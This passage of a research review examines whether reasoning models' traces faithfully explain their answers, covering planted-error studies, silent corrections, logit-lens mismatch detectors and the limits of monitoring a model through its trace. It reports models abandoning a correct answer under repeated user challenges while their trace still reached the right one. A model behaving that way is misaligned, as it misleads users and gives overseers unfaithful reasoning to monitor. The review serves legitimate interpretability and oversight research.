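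The split between silent bypass and open correction is much less reliable. Another language model classified the continuations, and across four versions of its instructions, the share of silent bypasses among those that avoided propagation ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other on 97.4% of them but with the original labels on only 76.0%, mostly because they labelled some continuations as silent bypasses that the model had labelled as open corrections. Silent bypass is therefore probably more common than the table suggests.

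The propagation figures are more reliable, though they also contain errors. In a random sample, human labels gave propagation rates of 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. The original labels had given 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but many of the apparent failures there were right answers that the scoring program had misread. Propagation still rises with difficulty after this correction, but by less than the table shows.

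The kind of error also matters. Changing a number in Gemma's solutions led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. False claims in words led to wrong answers in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of alteration, but these percentages don't show the 46-point difference between altered numbers and false claims on the harder arithmetic.

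For the distilled model, the altered steps were in the response, after the end-of-thinking token. If the original trace was still in the context, the model could have relied on the correct solution there. Its low propagation rates may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat an error inside the trace.

A silent bypass shows that the answer didn't depend on the altered step, but the model may still have used the step in the original run. For example, it might normally read 68 from its own text and recalculate it only when the text looks wrong. Propagation is easier to interpret, since the altered step did change the answer.

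Jia and Mu see problems with monitoring a model through its trace on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks the trace has little influence on the answer, and on hard ones the model follows a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. They seem to overstate the problem with hard tasks. If a wrong step leads to a wrong answer, a monitor that reads the finished trace can find the cause, in many uses before anyone acts on the answer.

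### A wrong trace followed by a right answer

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed errors inside the traces of reasoning models. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution and stopped right after a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6. The model under test then continued the trace, closed it and wrote its response.

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 carried the planted error, 3 + 4 = 6, through its trace and concluded that she earns $20. Its response then calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the $20.

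For the distilled models, this was the usual outcome. The table gives the share of GSM8K runs in which a right final answer followed a wrong trace, in the basic test and in two variants:

| Model | Basic test | Question hidden | Trace closed right after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 80.5% |
| R1-distilled, 8 billion | 55.1% | 41.4% | 67.3% |
| R1-distilled, 14 billion | 77.4% | 62.0% | 77.6% |
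| R1-distilled, 32 billion | 74.0% | 66.8% | 80.1% |

Qwen3-4B's figure in the basic test is low partly because it openly corrected the error in another 42.7% of runs. The distilled models did so in under 6%.

The researchers hid the question to test whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again from scratch. The rates fell but stayed high, so the models can't have relied on the question alone. In the published example, though, the trace still contains everything needed to redo the sum: the three eggs the woman eats, the four more she uses, and the 16 from which they are subtracted. The test therefore shows that the model can recalculate from the contents of the trace, but not that it had noticed the error.

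Memorisation doesn't explain the result either. When GPT-5 rewrote the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings, right answers still followed wrong traces in 49% to 72% of runs, depending on the model.

Phan and colleagues believe that the models silently detect the error during the trace and then correct it in the response. A simpler explanation is that the response contains its own working, and a model that works through a simple sum a second time will often get it right whether or not it noticed the first error. The runs in which they closed the trace right after the error support this explanation. Qwen3-4B answered correctly in at least 80.5% of those runs, compared with about 63% when it went on reasoning from the error. It didn't need the rest of the trace to recover, and the extra reasoning may have entrenched the mistake.

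The team's evidence from activations is inconclusive. Among runs with corrupted traces, a probe could distinguish those that recovered from those that didn't. But it read activations averaged over the response, so it may have been detecting whether the written solution was right or wrong. In a separate test, the team took the average difference in activations between recovered runs and ordinary runs and added it to the models' activations. This improved the models' accuracy at finding mistakes in other solutions by about two percentage points on one benchmark. The difference is therefore related to spotting errors, though the effect is small.

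The high recovery rates also seem to conflict with Garcia's finding that small models nearly always repeat a false answer at the end of their reasoning. The results probably differ because Phan and colleagues let the model write out a solution before it committed to a number.

### Do silent corrections happen naturally?

Without planted errors, a right answer rarely follows a wrong trace. Phan and colleagues report at most 1.9% on GSM8K and 0.4% on MATH-500, and call this the recovery rate. But these are shares of all runs, most of which had nothing to recover from. For the 8-billion-parameter distilled model on GSM8K, 15.6% of runs had a wrong trace and a wrong answer, so the share of wrong traces that ended well is

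$$\frac{1.9}{1.9+15.6}\approx 11\%$$

For the other models and sets, the same calculation gives between zero and about 9%, often based on only one or two problems. That is still far below the 55% for planted errors in the same model, which fits Tsui's finding that models fix planted errors much more often than natural ones.

Arcuschin and colleagues searched ordinary solutions for silent corrections, which they call restoration errors. They collected one solution per problem from five non-thinking models on GSM8K, a large set of competition problems, and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the solutions in several passes for a step that was wrong, mattered to the answer, and was later corrected without comment. It flagged between 0% and 2.14% of the correct solutions, depending on the model and dataset.

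The researchers regard this as a negative result. They suspect that the flagged problems were in the models' training data, so the models knew the answers and reached them despite faulty working. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is thin. It consists of two examples in which models recalled the text of old Putnam competition problems. The researchers had not searched the Putnam set, and neither model was among the five.

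Not all the flags are convincing. One flagged solution said that a character must stand "at least 1 foot" outside a dragon's range to be safe, then correctly worked out how far away she could stand. The wording is clumsy but hardly a mistake. Another solution wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y and two steps later used y = 2 × 70 = 140, which is closer to a real silent correction.

The search shows that silent corrections were rare in these models' visible solutions to fairly standard problems. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models, whose traces are much longer and contain far more intermediate results. Even if memorisation explains the flagged cases, the traces are no better as reports of how the model reached its answer, because a model that recalls 408 and writes faulty working above it has still left out what it relied on.

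### A right trace followed by a wrong answer

The opposite mismatch can occur when a user argues with the model. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked a model a question and then challenged its answer eight times in the same conversation. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to experts or suggested a particular wrong answer, but offered no new evidence.

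For each reply, another model read only the trace and identified the answer reached there. The researchers then checked whether the trace still reached the right answer the first time the reply changed from right to wrong. In one case, about where tonsillar tissue is found, the user asked "Are you sure?" and the model went through the options again in its trace and settled on C, the correct answer, but gave D in its response.

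| Qwen3-32B on | Thinking | Right answers that turned wrong | Trace still right at the first wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | On | 12.0% | 50.7% (of 67 cases) |
| General knowledge, four options | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% (of 179) |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | On | 17.5% | 50.0% (of 40) |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% (of 82) |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 32.0% (of 25) |

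The 50% is a share of the answers that changed, and most answers didn't. On the general knowledge questions with thinking on, roughly 6% of right answers became wrong while the trace stayed right, and another 6% became wrong along with the trace. With thinking off, the figures are about 4% and 26%. So thinking made mismatches only slightly more common. It mostly prevented cases where the written reasoning also became wrong, so mismatches made up a larger share of the answers that changed.

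Li and colleagues conclude that the mismatch depends on having a separate channel for the trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has one, showed a correct trace in 9 of 17 such cases on MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 4, which they ran without its thinking mode, did so in 2 of 9. Those counts are too small to compare with much confidence. The low rate on GSM8K makes sense because the answer there is the last step of the calculation, so it has less room to differ from the trace.

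The judge read at most 6,000 characters of each trace. If these came from the start, it would miss any change of answer after that point. GPT-4o, which confirmed the judge's reading in 86 of 100 mismatches, received the same shortened text and would have missed it too. However, such changes are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches, because another test found that the most probable answer letter right after the trace was the correct one in 84% of them.

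That test in effect forces an answer at the end of the trace, and it shows that the switch usually happened in the response. Studies of settling points often treat the forced answer after the full trace as the model's final answer, but the forced and final answers can differ when a user pressures the model.

On the general knowledge questions, Li and colleagues tried to fix these replies by rewriting the response to agree with the trace. This corrected 13% of the replies it was applied to but harmed 56%, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 points. They suggest that the rewritten response often picks up the user's wrong option because the trace discusses it too.

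Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more open form of conflict called "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps writing an answer that it has already rejected. In the 17 × 24 example, it might write "The answer is 398. No, it's 408. So the answer is 398", and so on. The conflict is visible in the trace, but the reason for it may not be. Such a trace would also be misleading in a study that counts changes between candidate answers, because each return to 398 would look like a harmful revision and each 408 like a repair, even though the model's stated conclusion stayed the same.

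### Counting mismatches step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to count mismatches at every step, for nine open-weight models on seven sets of questions. To estimate what a model had settled on, they used a method called the logit lens, which converts activations from a layer inside the network into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They considered the model committed at step t if the correct answer had a probability $p_t$ above 0.3. They then compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far:

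$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,(p_t>0.3)=w_t\,\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is true if the answer has appeared by step t, and T is the number of steps. Agreement averaged 61.9% across all models and question sets. It varied much more between question sets than between models, and ranged from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to over 90% on some other tasks.

Five detectors then sorted the disagreements and fired 168,302 times in all. A single step could set off more than one of them:

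| Label | What the detector looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | A mismatch during which the internal reading hardly changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | A large jump in the internal reading with no matching change in the text | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | A strong disagreement between the reading and the text | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement that ends in agreement | 5.2% |
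| Premature convergence | A reading that settles at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

The label "confabulated" suggests that the model made something up, but the detector doesn't check the content of a step. A sound check of 17 × 4 would get this label if the internal reading favoured 408 throughout and the text hadn't stated it yet. The results for this category mostly repeat, for more models, Boppana and colleagues' finding that text often continues after the answer is predictable. When the researchers replaced the text of steps that carried only this label, accuracy hardly changed, which is better evidence that those steps had little effect on the answer.

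The 5.2% for silent correction is a share of detector firings, not of traces. More importantly, the detector can fire without an error. Suppose the internal reading points to 408 from the first line and the trace, without any slip, states 408 in the last. The reading and the text disagree at first and then agree, which fits the description of a silent correction although there was nothing to correct. The figure therefore can't be compared with the rates from planted errors or from Arcuschin and colleagues' search.

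### Does a silent correction show that the trace isn't an explanation?

Silent corrections invite a broader conclusion about traces, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The trace contains an error that leads to a wrong answer.
2. The model gives the right answer and never mentions the error.
3. The written steps therefore didn't produce the answer.
4. The trace is therefore not an explanation of the answer.

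The third statement is true of the wrong step and whatever followed from it, but it may not be true of the rest of the trace. If the trace reads "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 398" and the response gives 408, the model may have kept the plan and the 340 and redone only the second product. The test with the hidden question supports this reading. The models had only the trace to work from, so they must have taken the quantities from it even though they discarded the error.

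A trace like this contains an error and doesn't report the recalculation, but part of it may well have caused the answer. Whether these flaws disqualify it depends on which kind of reliability the reader needs. The response often includes the missing recalculation, as in the ducks example, where a reader with both the trace and the response could see what had changed.

The argument is even weaker when applied to traces in general. Most of the evidence for silent correction comes from errors that researchers planted, often in problems that the model could solve easily. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic, nearly two thirds of the answers went wrong, so the written steps did matter there. A reader can't tell from an error-free trace which case applies. To find out, a researcher has to alter the steps one at a time and see whether the answer changes, which requires a model that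 will continue from an edited trace.
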